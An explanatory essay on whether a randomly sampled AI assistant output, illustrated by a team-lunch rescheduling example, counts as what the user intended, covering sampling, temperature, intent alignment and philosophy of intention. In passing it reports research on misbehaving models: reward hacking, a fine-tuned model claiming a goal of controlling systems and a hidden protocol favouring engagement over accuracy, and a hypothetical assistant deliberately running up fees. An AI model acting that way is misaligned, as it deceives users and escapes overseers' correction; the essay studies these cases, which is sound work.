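# When a Sampled Model Output Counts as What the User Intended

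## What happens between a request and an output, and what can "intended" mean?

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to answer questions, draft text and operate other software, such as calendars and booking sites. They generate their output by random sampling, so the same request can produce different results. This makes it harder than with an ordinary tool to say whether a given result is what the user intended. The answer depends partly on how the software works and partly on what philosophers and lawyers mean by intention, permission and responsibility.

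Suppose a user types "Move Friday's team lunch to next week" and wants it moved to next Friday. The assistant can edit the office calendar and use the caterer's booking system. If the user could send that request many times from the same starting point, the assistant would move the lunch to next Friday in 60 percent of the runs (outcome A) and to next Monday in 25 percent (B). In 10 percent, it would move the lunch to next Friday but also switch to a more expensive menu that nobody asked for (C). In the remaining 5 percent, it would cancel the booking and make a new one, for which the caterer charges a fee (D). These numbers are invented, but real assistants' outputs do vary in this way, and a user who sends the request once sees only one of the four outcomes.

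### From text to a finished output

The user's sentence is only part of what reaches the language model. The assistant's software joins it to the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, anything the assistant has looked up in the calendar, and a description of the available tools. The software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, that the model computes one raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

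Nothing up to that point has to be random. Chance enters when the decoder, a piece of software, picks one token. Suppose the assistant is filling in the new date, and "Friday" has a probability of 74 percent and "Monday" 26 percent. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks Friday if the number is below 0.74 and Monday otherwise. If the number is 0.81, the lunch moves to Monday. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again based on the updated text, and this repeats until the decoder picks a token that ends the model's turn.

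The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole sequence of numbers it produces. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, because the same model, text, software and seed give the same output. But a user who neither chose the seed nor could have worked out what it would produce has no more control over an 0.81 from an algorithm than over one from a roulette wheel.

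Each token becomes part of the text on which the next one depends, so a single unlikely draw can redirect everything after it. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, describes a classroom game of Twenty Questions in which a model answers yes or no about an object it is supposedly thinking of, although nothing in the program fixes an object. After establishing that the object was man-made, the player asked 16 times, from the same conversation history, whether it was relatively small. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The game that continued from a yes ended at a lamp, and the one that continued from a no ended at a car. Many assistants now write out reasoning first, so they may form a plan before they act. But that reasoning is also a sampled string of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, and a plan for Monday can come from the same kind of draw.

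Some systems run the whole loop several times for one request and keep the output with the highest automatic score, a method called best-of-n. The final output then goes to the user's screen or to another program.

### Temperature

Developers can often adjust how widely the draws spread, with a setting that goes by the name of temperature. At temperature T, softmax gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

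where zᵢ is the token's raw score. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between scores, so the favourite gains; dividing by a large T shrinks them. An equivalent recipe starts from the probabilities at T = 1, raises each to the power 1/T, and rescales the results so that they add up to one again. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. If each lunch outcome were a single draw, the squares would be 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.435, and dividing each by that total gives the right-hand column below.

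| Outcome | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: next Friday | 43% | 60% | 83% |
| B: next Monday | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| C: next Friday, dearer menu | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| D: cancel and rebook at a fee | 12% | 5% | 1% |

A low temperature helps this user only because the assistant's most likely answer happens to be the day the user wants. If Monday had been the most likely answer, the same setting would have made the wrong day nearly certain.

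In practice, tempering is applied token by token, which gives slightly different results from tempering whole outputs. The lunch example can be treated as three successive choices, which are whether to move or cancel (95 to 5), whether to move it to Friday or Monday (74 to 26), and, for Friday, whether to keep the old menu or use the more expensive one (86 to 14). Multiplying the probabilities along each sequence of choices gives the original 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities at each choice before multiplying gives about 86, 11, 2 and 0.3 percent.

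Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that applying temperature at each token differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs, and the difference can change which result is most likely. Sharpening whole outputs raises the probability of each one to a power, so an opening word's weight is the sum of those powers over its possible continuations. Token-level temperature instead adds the probabilities first and raises the sum to the power, which favours openings with many middling continuations. Suppose one opening word leads to a single complete output with a probability of 44 percent, and another leads to two outputs at 28 percent each. Squaring the probabilities of whole outputs makes the first opening come up 55 percent of the time, while squaring at the opening word makes it come up 38 percent of the time. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling,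 because temperature rescales the probabilities to add up to one at every token, while whole-output sharpening does so only once, over complete sequences. A low temperature therefore may not produce even the output that the model rates most probable overall.

Many current models don't let users change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Users of these models can influence which outputs are likely mainly through what they write.

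### Why temperature zero does not always repeat itself

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at a temperature of zero software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, without using a random number. Outputs can still vary, and Anthropic warns developers that even at 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when thousands of requests with fixed seeds were sent to OpenAI's service, the outputs diverged rarely, and at a small number of token positions.

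The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). A chip that adds in the same order rounds in the same way, but the order can change because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in load, and therefore in batch size, as the primary reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent results. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can reverse their order, and the outputs then diverge from that token onwards.

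The shifts are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, the top token's probability had an average standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 of a percentage point across four models and three batch sizes in the BF16 number format. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shift most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly shift. The probabilities for the lunch date fall in the more sensitive range, but a half-point shift cannot overturn a lead of 74 percent to 26. At temperature zero, the model would therefore choose next Friday practically every time, unless an earlier near-tie over an unimportant word changed the text on which the date depends. If the model had given Friday 50.2 percent and Monday 49.8, the day of the lunch could depend on how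 many other people were using the service at that moment.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that give identical outputs whatever the batch, though with drawbacks, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that such fixes have begun to appear in the software that runs models for customers. Outputs can still differ if the assistant looks things up and the calendar has changed between runs. Repeatability also doesn't show that the user intended an output, since an assistant could choose Monday every time whether or not the user meant Monday.

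### Text to read and acts that take effect

If the output appears on the screen as a proposal to move the lunch to Monday, the user can correct it with one line before anything changes. But if the assistant's software executes it as a calendar command, eleven colleagues receive an invitation for Monday. The draw that produced Monday may have been the same in both cases. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent in which a few tokens separate looking up an order from escalating the case. They recommend that software check actions and their details before executing them, especially where money or records are at stake.

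Checking everything with the user would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. In its guide, OpenAI offers developers a sample instruction that has the model do the preparatory work first, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". Under this instruction, the model doesn't need permission for reversible tasks or for anything the request strongly implies. By that standard, outcomes A and B could go through without a question, since a calendar entry can be moved back, and D should probably wait, since the fee can't be reversed. Reversibility is an imperfect test, though, because moving the entry back doesn't reimburse a colleague who changed a train ticket because of it.

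### Intention, and how it differs from its neighbours

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe opens *Intention* (1957) with three ways we speak of intention: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. In the lunch example, "I'm going to move the lunch" expresses an intention for the future, moving it is an intentional action, and avoiding a deadline may be the user's further intention in moving it.

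Intending differs from wishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that a person may want clean teeth and believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet not go until they intend to. An intention settles what a person will do, so they can build other plans on it. Someone torn between two equally attractive holiday towns cannot sensibly book a hotel until they intend to visit one of them. Similarly, a user who would quite like to get the lunch out of the way has a wish, whereas one who has settled on next Friday and asked a colleague to keep the day free has an intention. By contrast, Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. On either view, the user's state of mind exists before the draw and does not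 depend on its result.

The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. "I am going to fail this exam", an example in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, is a prediction when a gloomy student says it and a declaration of intent when a student determined to fail does. Anscombe's own illustration, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, compares a shopping list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the basket differs from the detective's list, he corrects the list, but if it differs from the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping. The user's intention works like the shopper's list, so when the assistant puts the lunch on Monday, the mistake is in the performance, and the user has no reason to revise what they meant. A user who knows the odds can also give Monday a one-in-four chance without intending it. The 60 percent measures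 how often the assistant produces next Friday, not how strongly the user intends it.

An instruction is words for someone or something else to act on, and it usually specifies less than the user intends. For example, a user might write "next week" when they mean one particular day out of the five working days.

Philosophers say that an action is intentional *under a description*, meaning that one action can be intentional when described one way and not when described another. In an example from Donald Davidson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. With outcome B, it may be true that the user sent a request, moved the lunch, moved it to next week, and moved it to Monday, but the user intended only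 the first three.

Anscombe sorted such descriptions by asking the person "Why?" A man pumping water into a house can say why he is moving his arm and why he is working the pump. If he answered that he was not aware of pumping water, he would not be doing that intentionally. A user asked "Why are you moving the lunch to Monday?" will likewise say they were not aware of doing so. The encyclopedia records an objection, however, that "I didn't realise" implies a complete lack of awareness, so the test may show only that people must be at least partly aware of what they do intentionally. This matters for sampled outputs because a user who has seen the assistant pick Monday before is not wholly unaware that it might do so again. The better reason for calling Monday unintended is that it was neither the user's goal nor a step towards it.

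### Four questions about one output

Someone who asks whether an output was "what the user intended" may be asking any of four questions. The first is whether the output *matches*, meaning that the user wanted it or would accept it, however it came about. The second is whether the user *brought it about intentionally*, meaning that it matches because the user's intention guided it there, and not by luck. The third is whether the act was *authorised*, meaning that the user's words and conduct permitted the assistant to do it. The fourth is whether somebody is *answerable* for the outcome, meaning liable to blame or legal responsibility, whether or not anyone intended it.

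With outcome A the answers usually agree, but not always. Suppose the assistant confuses the team lunch with a client lunch that another user wanted on next Friday, and so moves the team lunch to that day. The output still matches what the user intended, so the user will never notice the mistake, but the user's intention played no part in producing the match. An ordinary 60 percent draw falls somewhere between this mistake and an act fully under the user's control, depending on the role of luck.

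In outcome B, the assistant may have had authority to produce a result that does not match what the user wanted. The user did not want Monday, but Monday is in next week, so moving the lunch there was consistent with the words of the request. Whether the assistant also had the authority to do so depends on what other information it had, such as a year of team lunches that all fell on Fridays. In outcome C, the result can match without being authorised. Nobody gave the assistant permission to change the menu, and the user did not bring about the upgrade, but the result still matches if the user is delighted on seeing the new menu and would gladly have paid for it.

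D is the difficult case. Suppose the new booking is for next Friday, so the lunch is on the day the user wanted, but by a method the user never considered. "Move" may well cover cancelling and rebooking if that is how the caterer handles a change of date, but it is less clear that it covers spending money. The caterer will still expect someone to pay the fee, and it will not help the office much to say that nobody meant to incur it, particularly if the charge was listed on the booking page.

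## What do definitions of intent alignment say about a single output?

The four questions start from the user's intention, but the assistant may have aims of its own. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later named this property *intent alignment*, and he gave almost the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns motive, so an assistant that misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a bad side effect would not become more aligned by gaining the knowledge or ability it lacks.

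"Trying to do what the user wants" has two readings. In the *de dicto* reading, the AI aims at whatever the user wants, and has to work out what that is. In the *de re* reading, the AI aims at the particular thing the user in fact wants. In Christiano's example, an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI was trying to do what its operator wanted in the *de dicto* sense but not in the *de re* sense, because it was trying to buy apples rather than oranges. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the trip as aligned behaviour.

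Outcome B can be the same kind of mistake. An assistant might see that the last lunch this user postponed was moved to a Monday, take that for a habit, and book Monday again. It would be trying to do what the user wanted but getting it wrong. Another assistant might book Monday because its training rewarded it for taking the earliest free date. The eleven colleagues would receive the same invitation in both cases, but only the first assistant would be aligned. Outcome A doesn't show whether the assistant was aligned either, since one that always takes the earliest date will book next Friday whenever the caterer has nothing sooner.

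It can be hard to tell a mistaken belief about the user from a different aim. If an assistant keeps choosing Monday after several corrections, it becomes less plausible to say that it wrongly believes the user wants Monday. An error can also have neither cause. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe could read from six models' internal states whether a person sharing something wanted recognition or an evaluation, but that three of the six failed to act on this by default. An assistant might likewise represent that the user means Friday and still output Monday. On Christiano's division, this looks more like a failure of ability than of motive, though the assistant doesn't lack knowledge of what the user wants.

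### Which of the user's wants?

An AI can try to do something without achieving it, and what the user wants from one task can differ from their wider goal. Suppose the user wants a lunch the whole team can attend, but a client has just booked the team for next Friday at noon and the user hasn't seen the message. Outcome A achieves what the user wants from the task but defeats the wider goal. Outcome B achieves the wider goal, possibly by accident, but not what the user wants from the task. An assistant that chose Monday because it had read the client's message would be trying to serve the wider goal, but it should probably have asked first. Christiano's aligned AI would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be.

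Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with. The table applies them to the lunch, assuming that the user has always held team lunches on Fridays with the standard menu, has never paid a rebooking fee, and would choose Monday if they knew about the client.

| Target | A: next Friday | B: next Monday | C: Friday, dearer menu | D: Friday, rebooked at a fee |
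|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user said | Yes | Yes | Yes; the words don't mention the menu | Yes, if "move" covers rebooking |
| Expressed intentions: what the user meant | Yes | No | No | Doubtful; the day is right, the fee is not |
| Revealed preferences: what the user's behaviour suggests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Informed preferences: what the user would want if rational and informed | No | Yes | No | No |
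| Interests: what is best for the user | Probably not | Probably | No | No |
| Values: what the assistant morally ought to do | Depends on what the team owes the client | Depends on whether Monday excludes anyone | No, if it spends the office's money without permission | No, for the same reason |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target. Instructions can be followed too literally. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled for points without finishing the race. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour fits many sets of preferences, so a year of Friday lunches could reflect a liking for Fridays or a caterer's Friday discount. A rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or others, and an act in one person's interest can wrong somebody else. People disagree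 about values, and someone has to decide whose count. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these targets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats his question, "alignment with what?", and notes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences alone are not enough.

Developers also combine targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, asks Claude to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the user's final goals, unstated standards, right to decide and wellbeing. One of its examples of an unstated standard is that someone who wants code fixed probably doesn't want it in a different programming language.

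### One run or the whole distribution?

Even with the target settled, it is unclear whether the "assistant" that is trying to meet it is a single run or the model behind all the runs. In 5 percent of runs the assistant cancels the booking and pays for a new one, and in the others the same model does something else.

One reason to look at the whole distribution is that people usually infer aims from patterns, and a single odd result is weak evidence of an aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, build a measure on this idea. They keep the model fixed, sample it many times on the same task, and split its error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the error from leaning consistently towards a wrong answer, and variance is the error from scatter between runs. *Error-incoherence* is their term for the share of the total error that comes from variance.

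For the squared-error version of the lunch example, each run becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The target, A, is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the average over many runs is (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05).

Bias² = 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.235

Variance = 1 − (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.565

The total error is 0.8, and variance makes up 71 percent of it. For an assistant that always chose Monday, variance would make up none of the error, because the assistant would choose the same wrong day every time.

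Hägele and colleagues sampled several 2025 models at least 30 times per question on science, coding and safety. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

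Error-incoherence can show that a model does not pursue a stable wrong aim across runs, but it cannot show that a particular run had no aim. Suppose an assistant does A in 95 percent of runs and D in the other 5 percent. Its error-incoherence is 95 percent whether D is a slip or a deliberate attempt to run up fees.

The case for looking at the single run is that the user gets only one, and whatever guided that run moved the lunch. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such guidance inside a run. The researchers gave a coding model programs to write in two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) whose combined output represents the next step. Three tokens before the model began a step, a description decoded from these heads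 matched what it then wrote more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers inserted the same signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step there, in different code. The signal also remained recognisable while the model wrote the step.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that a model of this kind, which cannot simply carry a goal through a long stretch of text, recomputes the goal as it writes by comparing the instructions with the text so far. In a sampled run, that text includes the results of earlier draws. If an assistant has written "cancel and rebook" into its plan, the model could then derive its goal from that sentence, and the draw would have helped set the goal of the run. The experiments did not test this, because the prompts listed the steps and the model always took the highest-scoring token.

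Separate runs of a model can produce different stated aims. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes models whose samples contradict one another after extra training on a narrow kind of material. One model was trained on examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. One of its samples included the claim that the model's ultimate goal was to control any system it was part of. Another included a denial of hidden goals, followed by a description of an "Omega Protocol" that sometimes put user engagement ahead of accuracy. Someone who looks at the whole distribution of outputs will conclude that this model has no settled aim, even though each run, taken alone, may show a different one.

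Both should be careful about taking the words at face value. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model only talks, it is not obvious which of two contradictory statements reflects its real belief. Models that act offer better evidence because their actions can conflict with what they say. If the lunch assistant writes that it will keep costs down and then cancels and incurs a fee, we can at least compare what it wrote with what it did.

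The word "trying" seems to suit a single run better, and "aligned" the model. Suppose the calendar edit failed and the assistant cancelled because rebooking looked like the only way to get next Friday. In that run, the assistant was trying to do what the user wanted, however rarely such runs occur. If it cancelled to generate a fee, it was not trying to do what the user wanted, even if it behaved well in nineteen other runs. Those nineteen runs matter to someone deciding whether to keep using the assistant, though few people would call a model aligned if it ran up fees on purpose one time in twenty.

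### Testing for intention without asking the AI

An assistant's statements about its aims may be unreliable, so a definition of intention that does not depend on them would help. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. In its example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that Alice's car will burn too. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

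In general, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. For example, Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The set excludes the mailing list because the alternative would be as good without it.

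The other refinement deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive, and a submarine that hears nothing picks a direction at random. If it happens to enter the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. So the definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended the outcome. In symbols, the condition is

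E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in circumstances W]

where π is the policy the agent followed, π′ an alternative, and U how good the result is for the agent. Y is the set of intended outcomes, each fixed at the value it would have had under π. Neither Y nor W may include anything that the inequality could do without.

Suppose that in outcome D the assistant's goal was a lunch next Friday. Leaving the old booking alone would have been just as good if it had guaranteed that lunch, so the assistant intended the new date. It also intended the cancellation as a means, since it would not have cancelled if the booking had already been gone. It did not intend the fee, because guaranteeing a fee would not have made leaving the booking alone any more attractive. Ward and colleagues note that the law also has a wider notion, indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.

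The submarine's random turn excuses the spy because it happened regardless of what the spy did. The random draw takes effect through the assistant's own action, so it does not excuse the assistant in the same way. The framework models an agent's random behaviour as a fixed rule plus a private random seed, and it counts the seed among the circumstances. The assistant can therefore intend the cancellation in exactly the runs where the seed leads to it.

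Nobody can look up how good an outcome is for a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, an outcome was intended if the system acts differently when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every such change and switches policy only for a strictly better result. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

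In one demonstration, a user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get them medical attention. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

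Sampling is a further problem because outputs change even when nobody fixes anything. Two runs of the unaltered lunch request give different outcomes 56.5 percent of the time. If the first run produces D, the second differs 95 percent of the time. A tester who compared one run before the change with one run after it would therefore be most likely to judge the rarest outputs intentional, which is absurd.

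Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) recognized this difficulty when they turned the definition into a larger test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They wrote that a random model should not be credited with intentions just because its answer changed by chance, so they measured how consistently models adapted across many multiple-choice cases, with the temperature at zero. GPT-4 and the largest models from several other families scored close to perfect for helpful and harmless intentions. No model consistently showed an intention to use unethical means. However, GPT-4 had written the test questions, which the researchers acknowledge makes its own result partly circular.

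For a sampled assistant, the natural fix is to compare rates. If the assistant does A in 60 percent of runs, but almost never changes the booking once it learns that the lunch is already on next Friday, then it was aiming at next Friday. That result describes the distribution of outputs, so although the definition allows for an intention in a single run, the test in practice mostly detects intentions across many runs.

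*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent can have intentions even if it has no model of the world and cannot predict what its actions will do, although finding those intentions takes causal analysis from outside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines observation of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. It cites an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that behavioural methods falter when goals are coarse or underspecified. The request "Move Friday's team lunch to next week" is underspecified in this way. Sen Sharma and colleagues look most closely at the model's internals. Their main experiments use goals stated in the prompt, but they report that the same attention heads also gave informative readings of a rule that a prompt only implied through examples,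 and of a misaligned model's intentions.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Some philosophers would say that all of this looks for something that doesn't exist. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs, like a thermometer's readings, are about things only because people interpret them that way. In his view, neither randomness nor choosing among several candidates changes this. Randomness makes an output unpredictable without giving it an author, and a system that keeps one of several candidates picks it by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, not by weighing reasons.

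Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a system with the right organisation has the state, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching inputs to outputs as a person would does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That reply is stronger against a purely behavioural test than against the findings of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who identified an internal state that precedes an action, helps cause it and lasts while it is under way, and who therefore call goals functional states. Keshet can still say that the state means nothing to the model, but then no causal evidence would count against him, and a functionalist will ask what meaning requires beyond the right causal role.

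The other main reply comes from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a useful way to predict what it does. Keshet answers that successful prediction shows how people model a system, not what the system is. This objection may not matter much for Christiano's definition, because someone who wants to know whether the assistant will cancel bookings again can test "it was trying to keep next Friday" as a prediction.

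Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He writes that training teaches a model to predict human text and that sampling comes in only afterwards, but developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples outputs and is rewarded for good ones. Such models' habits of acting therefore come partly from the results of their own attempts, though this does not prove that they have commitments. Keshet is more convincing about the draw itself, since a random number of 0.81 is not a reason to choose Monday. If there was any trying in that run, it was in the process that produced the options and followed up the one drawn.

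### What this leaves open about the user

If researchers could read the assistant's goal perfectly and it was "whatever the user wants, which is probably next Friday", they would know whether the assistant was trying to do what the user wanted, but not what the user wanted. Christiano's definition depends on what the operator, H, wants, but does not include a way to determine it. He called "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

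Ward and colleagues' test can be applied to the user. If the lunch had already been on next Friday, the user would not have sent the message, so they intended the lunch to be next Friday. The test is less helpful with D, because the user may never have considered whether to cancel and rebook. In that case, they have no existing wish about the method for an assistant to discover, however hard it tries to do what they want.

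The assistant's aim also doesn't settle whether the user brought about a good result intentionally. In outcome A, the user wanted the lunch to be next Friday, the assistant was trying to give them what they wanted, and the lunch is next Friday. But the user may still have been lucky if the same request would have produced something else in four runs out of ten.

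## Does an output that fits the user's wish by luck count as intended?

Someone who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win, and wins, has acted on purpose and got what they wanted, but hardly anyone would say they won intentionally. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, makes the same point about a slot machine, and notes that a player would sound odd announcing an intention to win the jackpot with this pull of the lever. The user who gets outcome A is in a similar position, because a random draw put the lunch on the day they wanted.

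The user's 60 percent odds were far better than a lottery player's, but good odds may not be enough. In another of Kirley's examples, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. The player has a five in six chance of winning, but Kirley still denies that the win is intentional. People can also do things intentionally while doubting that they will succeed. Donald Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten legible copies, with no confidence that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson held that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally.

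Kirley argues that the copier's success may surprise him but comes from an ability he could use again, while the die player's win is a fluke even though it was likely. The philosophers Michael Thompson and Will Small disagree with Kirley about the copier. They think it matters whether he can check the stack and redo any copies that failed. If he gets only one attempt, they treat his success like the lottery winner's.

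### Causing a result in the right way

Davidson's causal theory may help explain what the lottery player lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls causal theories possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. In Davidson's version, a person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief make sense of the action and also cause it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells, but if that desire did not help cause him to go, it was not why he went.

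Davidson saw that being caused by a desire and a belief is not enough to make an action intentional. He described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally. In another of his examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Philosophers call such cases *deviant causal chains*.

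Requiring the desire to cause the result "in the right way" leaves open which way that is. One proposal for the climber is that deliberate movement responds to feedback. A person letting go on purpose would grip differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would stop on noticing that a safety latch still held the other man, but trembling hands don't adjust like that. A related proposal, from Harry Frankfurt and later Kieran Setiya, is that the desire must keep guiding the movement as it happens. For the pigs, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser required the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. Few plans unfold exactly, so their requirement depends on how much deviation "roughly" allows, and the encyclopedia lists no agreed solution.

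Barry (2009) argues in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* that theories which explain actions by their purposes, without treating those purposes as causes, must exclude lucky successes just as causal theories must. He imagines a terrible basketball player who flings the ball wildly, intending to score with that throw. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which turns on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. The throw achieves its purpose, but Barry thinks that people in such cases lack control because their intentions do not guide what happens.

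A lottery player plans to buy a ticket and have its number come up, and when the player wins, events follow that plan exactly. A rule against strange causal chains therefore doesn't explain why the win is unintentional.

### Skill and control

Mele and Moser (1994) also required that success draw on the agent's skill rather than luck. This explains why a beginner who throws one dart and hits the bull's-eye doesn't do so intentionally, and it fits how people talk. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) describes a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe about Jake, who wants to win a rifle contest. When Jake was an expert with perfect aim, 79 percent of participants said he hit the bull's-eye intentionally. When his hand slipped and the shot went wild but still hit the bull's-eye, only 28 percent said so.

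Skill can't be the full explanation, however, because luck also affects judgments about games that take no skill. In *Probability and intentional action*, Ericson, Denison and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 1,410 participants about a girl who wants a particular kind of gumball and gets one from a machine. In the first, participants were more willing to say she got it intentionally when the odds were good than when they were poor, but even with good odds they were lukewarm. Participants were more definite in the next two, in which she chose the machine with the better odds.

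The last two experiments tested whether the girl's expectations explained this. Both her expectations and her real odds mattered. People gave more credit to a girl who had improved her chances than to one who had merely become convinced she would succeed. An agent can also be too pessimistic. In a 2007 story by Mele and Fiery Cushman, an excellent bowler named Earl thinks the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary wood, and most participants said he knocked them down intentionally.

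Control fits the gumball results better than skill does, since choosing a machine is a way of controlling what comes out. But control is also a vaguer idea, and without an independent measure of how much control the girl has, "she had control" may be little more than another way of saying that she did it intentionally.

### Wanting something and getting it because of that

In *Luck and intentional action* (2026), the psychologist Tadeg Quillien argues that an outcome counts as intentional to the degree that it happened because the agent wanted it. In his account, people treat a cause as strong when it is both *necessary*, meaning the outcome would not have happened without it, and *robust*, meaning it would still have led to the outcome had the circumstances been slightly different. A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, but people name the lightning as the cause because oxygen without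 a spark would not have started a fire.

Jake's wish to hit the bull's-eye was necessary for the hit, since he would not have fired without it. But it was not robust, because he could easily have wanted the same thing and missed. Having a choice of gumball machines affects necessity. If Billy has only one machine, filled mostly with pink gumballs, he will probably get a pink one whatever colour he wants. If Suzy has two machines and wants grey, she will use the other one. So her getting pink depends on her wanting pink in a way that Billy's doesn't.

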